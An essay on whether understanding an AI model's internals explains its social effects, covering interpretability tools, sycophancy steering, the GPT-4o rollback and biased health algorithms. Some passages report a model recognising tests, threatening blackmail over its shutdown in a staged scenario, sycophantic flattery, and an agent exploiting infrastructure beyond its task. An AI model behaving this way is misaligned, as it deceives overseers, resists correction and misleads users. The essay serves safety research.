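# Explaining how an AI model works and explaining what its use does to society

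## Two questions about an AI system: how it computes and what its use does

An AI model of the kind now in wide use is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable quantities called weights. An automated training process sets the weights by working through data. Developers design this process, but they do not write the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that in almost all cases developers do not understand those steps either. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer them. Other researchers instead study what happens when people use the network, including who gains or loses work, what readers come to believe, and how a hospital or a bank changes the way it makes decisions.

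A mechanism-level explanation describes how a model's internal computation turns an input into an output. A consequence-level explanation describes what the use of a model changes in markets, institutions and people's lives, and why. Enough mechanism-level explanations might together explain a model's social effects, or even a complete account of its computation might leave those effects as opaque as before. To decide which is right, we need to be clear about what each kind of explanation explains, and about what "complete" and "opaque" mean.

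A mechanism-level explanation accounts for an output or a pattern of outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a function from inputs to outputs and describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of how that function computes its results. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) limits its definition to "model-level" explanations, which concern the network in isolation. A language model in this strict sense only returns probabilities for the next token (a word or a fragment of one). People use a larger piece of software that picks tokens from those probabilities, may call other tools and may run several models together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that model-level explanations explain less where the relation between the network and the surrounding software is complicated,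 and less still where many AI agents interact. They compare that last case to a marketplace, which an analysis of the individual traders may fail to explain.

A consequence-level explanation explains a change in the world, and the model's outputs are only some of its causes. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with misinformation. Tests of the model can show how readily it produces false statements, but whether those statements deceive anybody depends on who reads them, in what application, and whether the text is labelled as synthetic. Whether public trust in shared media then declines also depends on factors such as the norms people follow when they pass on information and the existence of fact-checking institutions. Some effects, possibly including a growing sameness in what people write, appear only at scale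 and would not be visible in any single conversation with a chatbot.

### A class with one A

*What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?* (Haslanger, 2015) works through an example of this gap from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981). An instructor grades a class of fifty on a curve fixed in advance: one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her final paper is the best in the class and the curve allows only one A. Her paper is also original and thoughtful, but that doesn't explain the A, because if ten students had written such papers, nine of them would still not have received one.

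Haslanger's analysis focuses on the alternatives assumed in a "why" question. If each of fifty students could receive any of three grades independently of the rest, there would be 3^50 possible grade sheets, about 7 × 10^23. Only about 3 × 10^15 of them, roughly one in 227 million, have the one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs that this instructor allows. Explaining Mary's grade as though it could vary on its own treats all the other sheets as possible too.

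Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) apply the example to machine learning in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, where they argue for explaining some outputs by the social structures around a model. Mary's paper corresponds to an output, and the story of how she came to write it corresponds to a mechanism-level explanation. Even a complete story, including the thought behind every sentence, would leave out the other forty-nine papers and the curve.

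Given the other papers and the rule, the quality of Mary's paper does explain her A, because with a worse paper she would have lost it to somebody else. So in Garfinkel's example, facts about the part help explain the outcome but are not sufficient on their own.

### Three grades of knowing a model's inside

People mean different things by knowing what happens inside a model. At a minimum, they may mean having the weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model on any input, read every intermediate number and repeat the experiment exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of the body, but they add that researchers know each part of the model without understanding the whole. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) presents the same situation as a limit of naive reductionism, since a network's behaviour can stay opaque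 to people who know everything about its low-level components.

A stronger grade is having an understandable account of the computation. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a satisfactory account has a high-level algorithm that tracks the model's internal computation (the "what") and a specification of how and where the network's parts carry out that algorithm (the "where"). Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. Sharkey and colleagues mention a study of a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums by carrying digits, but the network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. An explanation based on carrying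 could match every answer and still misdescribe the computation.

The strongest grade is the ability to predict and alter the model's output on any input. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding in nearly this way, as using knowledge of the mechanisms to predict behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as more precise control. An account can be understandable without providing this ability. Barez and colleagues report that researchers can identify an internal mechanism, confirm by experiment that it causes a behaviour, and still fail to control the behaviour reliably. An intervention that steers one model on one task may not work on another model or in another setting.

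With a model's weights, one can predict its output on any single input by running it. But running the model cannot establish a claim about all inputs, such as that no phrasing of a request will ever elicit a certain behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

From here on, full internal interpretability means the strongest grade of interpretability, in which people have a faithful, understandable account of everything a model computes and can predict and alter its output on any input. Nobody has this for a large model today, and it may be unattainable, since some of what networks compute may have no faithful description in human language. It is still a useful hypothesis, because if social effects stay unexplained even with full interpretability, immature research cannot be the reason.

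### A notation for social outcomes

A social outcome depends on the model, on the people who use it and on the setting in which they use it. In symbols,

Y = F(m, u, e).

Y is any outcome one can specify, such as the number of people who take a wrong dose of a drug or the share of loan applications that banks refuse. The letter m stands for the model, considered as a function from inputs to outputs, and u for the users: who they are, what they ask and what they do with the answers. The letter e stands for the environment, including laws, incentives, institutions, the software wrapped around the model and any other models nearby. F is the process by which m, u and e jointly produce Y. The split roughly follows the layers that Weidinger and colleagues use for safety evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Nobody can write F out for a real society, but the formula helps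 to keep track of who knows what.

Suppose two towns use the same question-answering model, and the outcome of interest is harm from false answers. In this invented example, the model answers falsely 1 percent of the time on cooking and 10 percent of the time on drug doses. Researchers know this exactly, for every possible phrasing, and they know why. In the first town, nine in ten questions are about cooking and the rest are about doses, so 1.9 percent of answers are false. In the second town, nine in ten are about doses and the rest are about cooking, so 9.1 percent are false. But pharmacists in the second town check most of what the model says, so people there act on only one false answer in twenty, while people in the first town act on all of them. As a result, people act on a false answer after about 0.5 percent of questions in the second town and 1.9 percent in the first.

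More generally, the rate at which people act on false answers is the sum, over all possible questions x, of

p(x) × q(x) × a(x),

where p(x) is the share of questions that are x, q(x) is the probability that the model answers x falsely, and a(x) is the probability that the person acts on the false answer. Full internal interpretability supplies q for every x. It does not supply p, which describes what people ask, or a, which describes what they do next. Because the three quantities multiply, q is indispensable here and also useless on its own.

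Both u and e also change over time. People who got a bad answer last month may ask something else this month, and pharmacists who have found few errors may check less. This month's outcome therefore affects next month's u and e. The model can change as well, because developers retrain it. Weidinger and colleagues describe one way this happens, in which the opinions of the human annotators who label data shape what an AI system later does. A complete account of m therefore covers only one version of the model, and the next version needs a new account.

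### Explaining, predicting and controlling an outcome

Calling an effect opaque could mean that nobody can explain it, that nobody can predict it or that nobody can control it. These don't always go together. *Prediction and explanation in social systems* (Hofman, Sharma and Watts, 2017) observes that people use the word "understanding" both for making sense of something and for predicting it, and that neither implies the other. It cites a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were in their most-visited location 70 percent of the time. A forecaster who always guessed that location would be right 70 percent of the time without knowing why people were there. People can also make sense, after the fact, of events that nobody could have predicted.

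Control is also possible without prediction. Garfinkel's instructor can guarantee ten As by changing the curve, without knowing who will get them. In an example of Haslanger's, she hides a treat inside a ball and throws the ball for her dog, and it rolls down a hill into a gully. Saying that the treat was in the ball and the ball rolled downhill is a better explanation than tracing the treat's path centimetre by centimetre, partly because it would still hold if she had thrown the ball higher or with some spin, and partly because it suggests catching the ball. An explanation in terms of the larger object can be less detailed and more useful for intervening.

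Full internal interpretability includes, by definition, control over a model's outputs. That means control over m, but only sometimes over Y. If engineers halve q in the example above, the harm also halves, provided nothing else changes. But if users notice the improvement and stop checking, a rises as q falls, and the harm may drop by much less than half or not at all.

### What "just as opaque" could mean

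The claim that an AI system's social effects would stay just as opaque even if researchers fully understood its internal workings has at least three readings, some much stronger than others.

On the boldest reading, people who know a model's internals can explain, predict and control Y no better than people who don't. This is different from claiming that the model makes no difference to Y, which hardly anybody would defend. A model can matter enormously while knowledge of its internals adds little, if outside tests already reveal its outputs well enough. This reading is therefore most plausible for common behaviour that is easy to test, and least plausible where behaviour is rare or a model's outputs conceal what it is doing. Barez and colleagues list hidden aims such as deception among the cases that most need mechanistic methods.

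A more moderate reading is that knowing a model's internals helps but is not enough. Weidinger and colleagues take this view of capability tests, which they call critical but insufficient for judging safety. Smart and Kasirzadeh take the same view of explanations drawn from the model, and illustrate it with an imaginary hiring model that keeps recommending men for executive posts. A standard technique attributes one man's higher score to his ten years of leadership experience, against a woman's seven. Auditors then discover that the model learned from two decades of hiring in which 85 percent of executives were men, and that it deducts points for career gaps, which the women had more often. A good mechanism-level explanation would expose the deduction, but not why women had more gaps, because those reasons lie outside the model. Smart and Kasirzadeh want to explain an output rather than a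 social effect, but explaining a social effect would also require facts from both inside and outside the model.

The last possibility is that the effects are unknowable in principle. Hofman and colleagues make this precise by contrasting two imaginary worlds. In "skill world", success depends almost entirely on some property of the book, song or person, so anyone who could measure that property could predict success almost perfectly. In "luck world", success depends on outside factors that are effectively random, so even the best possible predictor can only guess that everything will have average success. Where real societies lie between the two is mostly unknown, because researchers have worked out the theoretical limit on prediction only for a few special cases.

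But if this reading is right, it counts against surveys and field experiments as much as against interpretability, so it gives no reason to single out interpretability. It also rules out only some predictions. In luck world, nobody can say which song will be the hit, but an observer can still know that a few will do vastly better than the rest. How predictable an outcome seems also depends on how researchers pose the question. When Hofman and colleagues reanalysed a month of Twitter posts, using the same data source and type of model throughout, one defensible choice of measure and sample would have led a researcher to call the predictions extremely accurate, while another would have left 60 percent of the variation unexplained.

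Failing to derive an AI system's social effects from its internals also doesn't show that those effects are unknowable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise the possibility that low-level explanations of neural networks never convert into higher-level ones, and point out that it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics. Engineers used thermodynamics to build steam engines without settling that question.

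A single social effect that somebody worked out from a model's internals, and could not have worked out from tests, would refute the adds-nothing reading. If everyone could inspect an algorithm and its effects still came as a surprise, inspection was not enough in that case, which fits both the moderate reading and unknowability. The way to distinguish those two is to check whether researchers managed to measure or forecast the effect by other means. If they did, that effect at least was not unknowable.

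## The case for starting with the inside of the model

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that many of the risks of generative AI come from people not knowing how it works. Developers do not write a neural network's steps themselves, so they have no design to consult when they want to rule out a harmful behaviour. They can test the model, but testing works badly for behaviour such as deception. Amodei compares testing for deception to asking people whether they are terrorists.

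Amodei was writing about the dangers of particular systems and doesn't offer a general theory of how AI affects society. But his essay contains much of the material for one, and a reader can reconstruct the rest.

The argument needs the premise that a model affects society only through its outputs. Amodei never states this premise, so it is a reconstruction. If it holds, anyone with complete knowledge of m knows everything the model itself contributes to Y. The premise is nearly true, but people also act on their beliefs about a model. For example, an employer might stop hiring after reading about a system she has never used.

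The argument also assumes that a fault inside a model recurs wherever people use that model, a premise that is again a reconstruction. A careless doctor harms only her own patients, but thousands of clinics may run copies of the same model. In a hypothetical example, a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, the model gives the dangerous answer about a thousand times a day. Researchers who had found the mechanism behind the answer would not have needed to see it in testing to catch the problem.

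The usual argument for learning the mechanism rather than running a bigger test is that knowledge of causes can hold in conditions nobody has observed yet, an idea economists know from the Lucas critique. Amodei applies it to jailbreaks, ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. At present, a company learns that a jailbreak exists only when somebody finds it. He thinks people who could see inside the model might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. The general principle is broader than what he writes, but it has some support. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which researchers used a model's internal mechanisms to predict its errors on kinds of data they had not tested.

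Amodei says that developers could find a fault inside a model and correct it before it does harm. He hopes for something like an MRI scan for models. A doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to see whether it is working, and developers would do the same with a model before releasing it. He adds that they should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the results of the scan, because then the scan would stop being an independent check. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei would bet strongly on a working "MRI for AI" within five to ten years of the essay.

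This is a case for preventing harm, which doesn't require knowing how the harm would have spread. A food inspector can destroy a contaminated batch without knowing who would have eaten it. So Amodei could be entirely right about the value of interpretability even if a model's wider effects stayed hard to explain. He does mention one way explanations would change those effects directly. Where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, they can't use a model nobody can explain, so better interpretability would lead to AI being used in more places.

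### How far the field has come

Amodei wrote at a hopeful time, when Anthropic and others had been using sparse autoencoders to break a network's activity down into "features", many of which correspond to concepts people recognise. Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

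By the end of the year, one of the leading teams, Nanda's group at Google DeepMind, had given up on near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The group had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which turned out to be good at suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simpler methods did better. The group now picks a task that it can measure on current models and that is relevant to a larger safety goal, and uses whatever method works.

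Nanda's favourite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0 percent of the time in Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, but this was because it had become much better at detecting tests. Researchers subtracted the model's internal activity on prompts that described a real user from its activity on prompts that described a test, then removed the difference while the model ran. This made the tests informative again. Nanda is scathing about how little the ambitious research contributed to this, but the crude method that worked still involved changing the inside of the model.

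In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a more powerful tool. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that a model's internal state disposes it to produce, whether or not it produces them. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers called an activation. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, for the current token and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts, which gives a single matrix for each layer:

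J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer).

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's own procedure for turning its last layer into words gives a ranked list of words. The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from what happens to follow in one text.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes how the team tested whether these words play a part in the computation. Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the word "spider" shows up in the lens although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6.

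The team also applied the lens to a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmails the executive in this scenario. But the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when the researchers switched off the patterns linked to being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Anthropic cautiously concludes that the good behaviour may have depended in part on the model recognising that it was being tested. If so, the outside test was misleading, and the researchers found this out by looking inside the model. This counts against the claim that knowing a model's internals adds nothing to what we know about it, at least where its outputs are concerned.

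The lens is still far from making the model fully interpretable. The patterns it picks out account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, it detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and nobody knows what determines which concepts appear in those patterns. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) is a set of invited responses to the discovery. In it, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the discovery an important step towards interpretability, and Nanda reports replicating some of the findings on another model. But Dehaene and Naccache also recall earlier work from the group behind the discovery, in which a model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

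Orgad and colleagues take a sober view of interpretability research as a whole. Other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, and seldom credit them with changing how anyone trains or evaluates a model. In one comparison, prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. Most interpretability methods also need access to a model's weights, which companies often keep private for the models that worry people most. Orgad and colleagues still think the field can be useful now, for example by finding training data that makes a model worse, or by using signs of uncertainty to decide when to pass a question to another system.

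### Finding a direction for sycophancy

One of the simplest internal methods treats an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and looks for a direction that goes with some trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in work from Anthropic's research programme, call such directions persona vectors. The traits they studied include sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them whether or not they are right. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) describes the original method as an automated pipeline that starts from a description of a trait, generates contrasting responses and filters them. Researchers can use the resulting vector to monitor the trait or change how strongly a model shows it.

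*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) extracts a sycophancy vector in much the same spirit. It uses 100 questions in which the user states a false belief. Each comes with one answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. The researchers run both answers through the model and record the average activation at layer 20 over the words of each answer. If s is this average for a sycophantic answer and t the average for the truthful answer to the same question, the direction is

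d = (1/100) × the sum of (s − t) over all 100 questions.

Each subtraction removes much of what the two answers share, such as their topic. Averaging the differences then leaves mostly what distinguishes the sycophantic answers. Dividing d by its length gives a vector v of length one.

To monitor a new conversation, researchers can take its activation h and calculate how far it extends along v, which is the dot product h · v. To steer the model, they replace h with

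h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes away from sycophancy.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for truthful ones. The difference is (2, 0), so v is (1, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 2.5, which is closer to the sycophantic average than to the truthful one. Steering with α = −1.5 moves it to (1, 4). The first number now matches the truthful average, and the second, which might represent the conversation's subject, is unchanged.

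Kelkar and colleagues measured how well steering works on two open models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They used 300 philosophy questions in which the user gives an opinion and the model picks one of two answers. Without steering, Gemma picked the answer that matched the user's opinion 59.7 percent of the time and Qwen 84 percent. A vector built from about 2,000 labelled pairs of answers reduced Gemma's rate by 8.9 percentage points. A vector for the role of a sceptic, which other researchers had extracted without any data about sycophancy, reduced it by 9.6 points. When steered towards the sceptic, Qwen still gave the correct fact in response to all 16 true and false claims the researchers tried, so the steering did not make it contradict everything.

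But the method is rather blunt. On Qwen, random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy on average, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network at all. Steering too strongly made Qwen repeat itself in loops. The sceptic vector and the purpose-built vector had similar effects, although their directions were almost unrelated. In Amodei's medical terms, a drug can work before doctors know the cause of the disease, and successful steering likewise doesn't show that anyone has found the mechanism that makes a model sycophantic.

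Researchers also mean different things by sycophancy. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) distinguishes a model that abandons a correct answer when the user objects from one that is only agreeable, because a model can apologise without changing its answer. A vector for one of these behaviours may miss the other, or there may be no usable vector. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a negative result for models that give way under pushback, and mentions another study in which steering worked only in a few middle-layer components.

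### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

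The cause was how OpenAI had trained the update. In this stage, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and an automated process makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

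Before release, the new version of the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

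A sycophancy vector might have given a clearer warning. Engineers could have run the old and new versions on the same prompts and compared their average scores along the vector. They could then have tested each change the same way, both separately and together, to see whether the combination caused the problem. This is a conjecture, and the mixed results on Gemma and Qwen suggest the readings might have been noisy.

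But an ordinary test of the model's answers could have given the same warning, and OpenAI began adding one to its release process after the rollback. Anyone who knows enough to build a sycophancy vector could also write a sycophancy test. The fault showed plainly in the outputs and OpenAI wasn't measuring it, which is a much easier problem than detecting a fault that a model hides. There is a stronger case that tools such as sparse autoencoders and the J-lens would have added something, because they don't require researchers to name the trait in advance. Even then, someone at OpenAI would have had to treat an odd internal reading as a reason to delay a release that users appeared to like.

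The vector could not have shown how the flattery affected people. One of OpenAI's biggest lessons was how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier. An agreeable answer about a poem and one about leaving a marriage might score the same along v, but the harm each does depends on who is asking and whether that person acts on it, the p and a of the earlier formula. OpenAI lists mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns but gives no figures for any of them, and those figures could not have come from the network's activations.

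A complete account of the new model's computation would have shown how it produced flattery, but not why OpenAI ended up with a model that flattered people. Part of the reason is that users pressed thumbs-up when ChatGPT agreed with them, and OpenAI used those clicks as a reward.

### If full understanding is out of reach

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the kind of understanding Amodei hopes for will never arrive. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking every molecule, and they think neural networks are complex systems of the same kind, which researchers should study through their higher-level patterns. They also doubt that anyone could compress a model that takes up terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to use. If that were possible, engineers could presumably have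 built a much smaller model in the first place. Any explanation that short will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott back this up with past results from the field. In one study, researchers tested a method that highlights the parts of an image a model supposedly relies on. It produced almost the same pictures after they set some of the model's layers to random values. In another, a team spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but their explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explaining a network part by part, not to looking inside it. They favour representation engineering, which works with patterns across many neurons and is closely related to steering with a sycophancy vector.

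Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, formalize the worry about compression by proving that four conditions cannot all hold at once: the AI operates in a complex environment, it performs well, people can interpret the explanation of its behaviour, and that explanation is completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate the AI's output probabilities from its text to any desired precision. They use the explanation's length in place of a definition of interpretability, because people can read and remember only so much. An explanation must therefore be short to be interpretable, though being short may not be enough.

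For an input x and an output y, their inequality is

−log Q(y|x) + L + 2 log(L + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives to y, L is the maximum encoded length of the explanation, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the AI. C(y|x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of y given x, the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The inequality holds because somebody with a faithful explanation can calculate Q and use it to give likely outputs short codes, so specifying y takes only about −log Q(y|x) further bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces y, so this program must be at least C(y|x) bits long. If good outputs are complex but the AI gives them high probability, the explanation therefore has to be long.

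The result is weaker than it may sound. A program can always produce y by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of y. For any one input, then, the inequality can't require an explanation much longer than the output, and people can easily read a page of text. The explanation may have to be much longer if the outputs are very long or if it must also cover the network's internal numbers, which Suzuki and Wang allow for by counting those numbers as part of the output. They also acknowledge that nobody can calculate the complexity of a real environment, and that their theorem doesn't limit explanations that are only partly faithful. They recommend explaining the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for a given use.

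This argument only supposes that a model's internals can be fully interpreted, so even a much stronger impossibility result than Suzuki and Wang's theorem would leave the question about social effects open. The supposition is coherent because their theorem rules out only short explanations, and we can imagine readers with enough time and memory to understand a long one.

The objection does more damage to Amodei's practical case, though it affects some parts more than others. Developers can try to repair a faulty mechanism without understanding the rest of the network. As Amodei says, this is not all-or-nothing. But to guarantee that a model will never deceive anyone, they would need to know that no unexamined part of the network can produce deception, and they can't learn that from a tool that covers less than a tenth of the network's activity.

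## The case that social effects lie outside the model

Even if a tool showed all of a network's activity and people understood everything it showed, many researchers who study technology's place in society would expect them to learn rather little about the network's effects. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, trace the opposite hope to an old ideal of transparency, which holds that people who can see a system can know how it works and can therefore govern it. They list ten ways this ideal fails. For example, the public may see a corrupt practice clearly but have no power to stop it, or an organisation may obey a disclosure rule by releasing so many records that nobody finds the ones that matter.

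These are mostly objections to disclosure as a policy, and a good explanation would answer some of them. A flood of records is less of an obstacle to people who understand them. But Ananny and Crawford also make a philosophical claim that a better explanation of the algorithm would not answer. They recommend looking across systems rather than inside them, by tracing how software connects with the people and institutions around it. They think a system's complexity arises from these connections and is not contained in the code. Still, they argue only that inside knowledge is insufficient. They accept that seeing a system's inner workings can provide insight, and that people grasp its significance best when they understand both the inner workings and the outside connections.

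### Four questions and three scales

The biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen thought a behaviour needs four kinds of explanation. One can ask what mechanism produces a bird's song, how the individual bird acquired it, what function it serves now, and how it evolved. Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues ask the same questions about machines in *Machine behaviour* (2019).

When a driverless car changes lanes in a particular way, the mechanism is the driving software and the sensors and steering it works through. The development of the behaviour includes the data engineers trained the software on and the updates they sent out later. Its function concerns why cars that drive like this become common, which depends partly on what buyers want. Its evolutionary history includes older software that engineers reused and whatever assumptions that software contained.

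Researchers can ask each of the four questions about one machine, a collection of machines, or machines and people together, which makes twelve combinations. An explanation of a single network's computation belongs to just one of them, the mechanism of an individual machine. It covers only part of that combination, since Rahwan and colleagues also count the car's sensors and steering as part of the mechanism.

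The twelve combinations may not matter equally, and Rahwan and colleagues call for more work on interpretability. They warn that people who have an algorithm's source code may still be unable to predict its output. Full internal interpretability would, by definition, remove that obstacle, but it would not remove another difficulty they mention, which is that the environment may be changing, perhaps because of the algorithm itself.

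### What a model is never told

Whether an output does harm depends partly on facts that never reach the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the example of phishing in *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is close and that the recipient should click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, and a criminal who wants help with the email doesn't need to show the model that page. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse ordinary emails too.

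If a marketer and a criminal type exactly the same request, and the model receives nothing else, it has the same probability of giving any particular answer to each of them, and its activations can't reveal which of them is typing. Disinformation raises the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could therefore ask a truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

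They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, in places such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They still think that aligning models and testing them for dangerous behaviour has some use. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They say it makes sense to study models when the problem is people relying too much on flawed legal or medical advice, though they treat that problem as outside their scope.

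Some kinds of misuse are exceptions as well. Sexual material depicting children is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so they want models to refuse to produce it. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader's comment, because a model can't determine whether the person depicted has consented. They still think that refusing to generate any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off. So building a refusal into the model can make sense even when the model lacks the decisive fact, provided that refusing everyone burdens honest users little enough, which is true for nude images but not for emails.

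Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the wider system or its deployment. He thinks blanket statements that exclude either level are unhelpful. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. The two pieces also address partly different questions, since Narayanan and Kapoor ask where one can find out whether a use of AI is safe, while O'Keefe asks where one can usefully intervene.

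A problem can have causes outside a model and still be addressed by changing the model. In Smart and Kasirzadeh's imaginary hiring example, the reasons women had longer career gaps lay outside the model. Yet three of the four remedies they suggest change the model or its training data, for instance by adding 500 profiles of successful executives who had taken career breaks. The fourth, a human review of candidates who score badly because of such breaks, changes what the company does with the scores.

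The argument from missing facts also applies only to facts the model lacks. A model that writes one email has much less information about the situation than an agent that carries out a whole task. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes an agent involved in the recent hacking of the AI company Hugging Face. The agent wrote that exploiting outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope of its task, but that it should continue because the task was otherwise impossible and its peers were doing it. A decisive fact about the harm was therefore in the agent's own text, where somebody could have read it.

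For phishing, the argument shows that knowing how the model works is not enough to explain its social effects. But that knowledge still helps, because how many people click on the link depends partly on how persuasive the model's emails are.

### A forecast of cost used as a measure of need

Facts outside a model can also mislead the people who build it. Smart and Kasirzadeh's main example comes from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), who studied an algorithm that US hospitals commonly used to allocate scarce health care. It gave each patient a risk score that was supposed to reflect how much care they needed, but the algorithm actually predicted how much their care would cost. Care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. As a result, Black patients got lower scores than equally ill White patients and had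 to be much sicker to be referred for extra help.

In a simplified example with invented figures, each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to a White patient's costs, a Black patient with the same conditions costs $1,800 less in total, and the algorithm forecasts every patient's costs perfectly. The hospital offers extra care to anyone whose forecast is at least $10,000. A White patient qualifies with five conditions. A Black patient with five conditions has a forecast of $8,200 and doesn't qualify, while one with six has a forecast of $10,200 and does. Better forecasting would not remove this disparity, because the forecasts are already perfect.

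A complete account of the algorithm's computation would show how each item in a patient's record raised or lowered the score, and therefore why one patient scored lower than another. Smart and Kasirzadeh expect that such explanations would highlight cost but would not reveal the racial inequality behind the costs. The computation also would not show that hospitals were treating the score as a measure of need, because people made that decision.

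The design documents would be more revealing. They would show that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict cost as a stand-in for need. Anyone who knew this and knew about the $1,800 gap could have predicted the bias without looking at the computation. The documents would also point to the remedy that Obermeyer and colleagues recommended, which is to train the algorithm on labels that measure health better.

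But the documents could not explain why equally ill patients cost different amounts. Smart and Kasirzadeh explain this through social history. Black patients had long had less access to care, and their communities had received too little investment in health care. This history explains why cost was a bad measure of need, and gives people a reason to distrust other algorithms that use spending in the same way.

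Smart and Kasirzadeh claim only that social structures partly explain what a model does, and they say such explanations are not always useful. In this case, a developer could have replaced the target without knowing the whole history. But she would have needed to know that the costs understated Black patients' illness, and to have enough medical knowledge to choose a better target.

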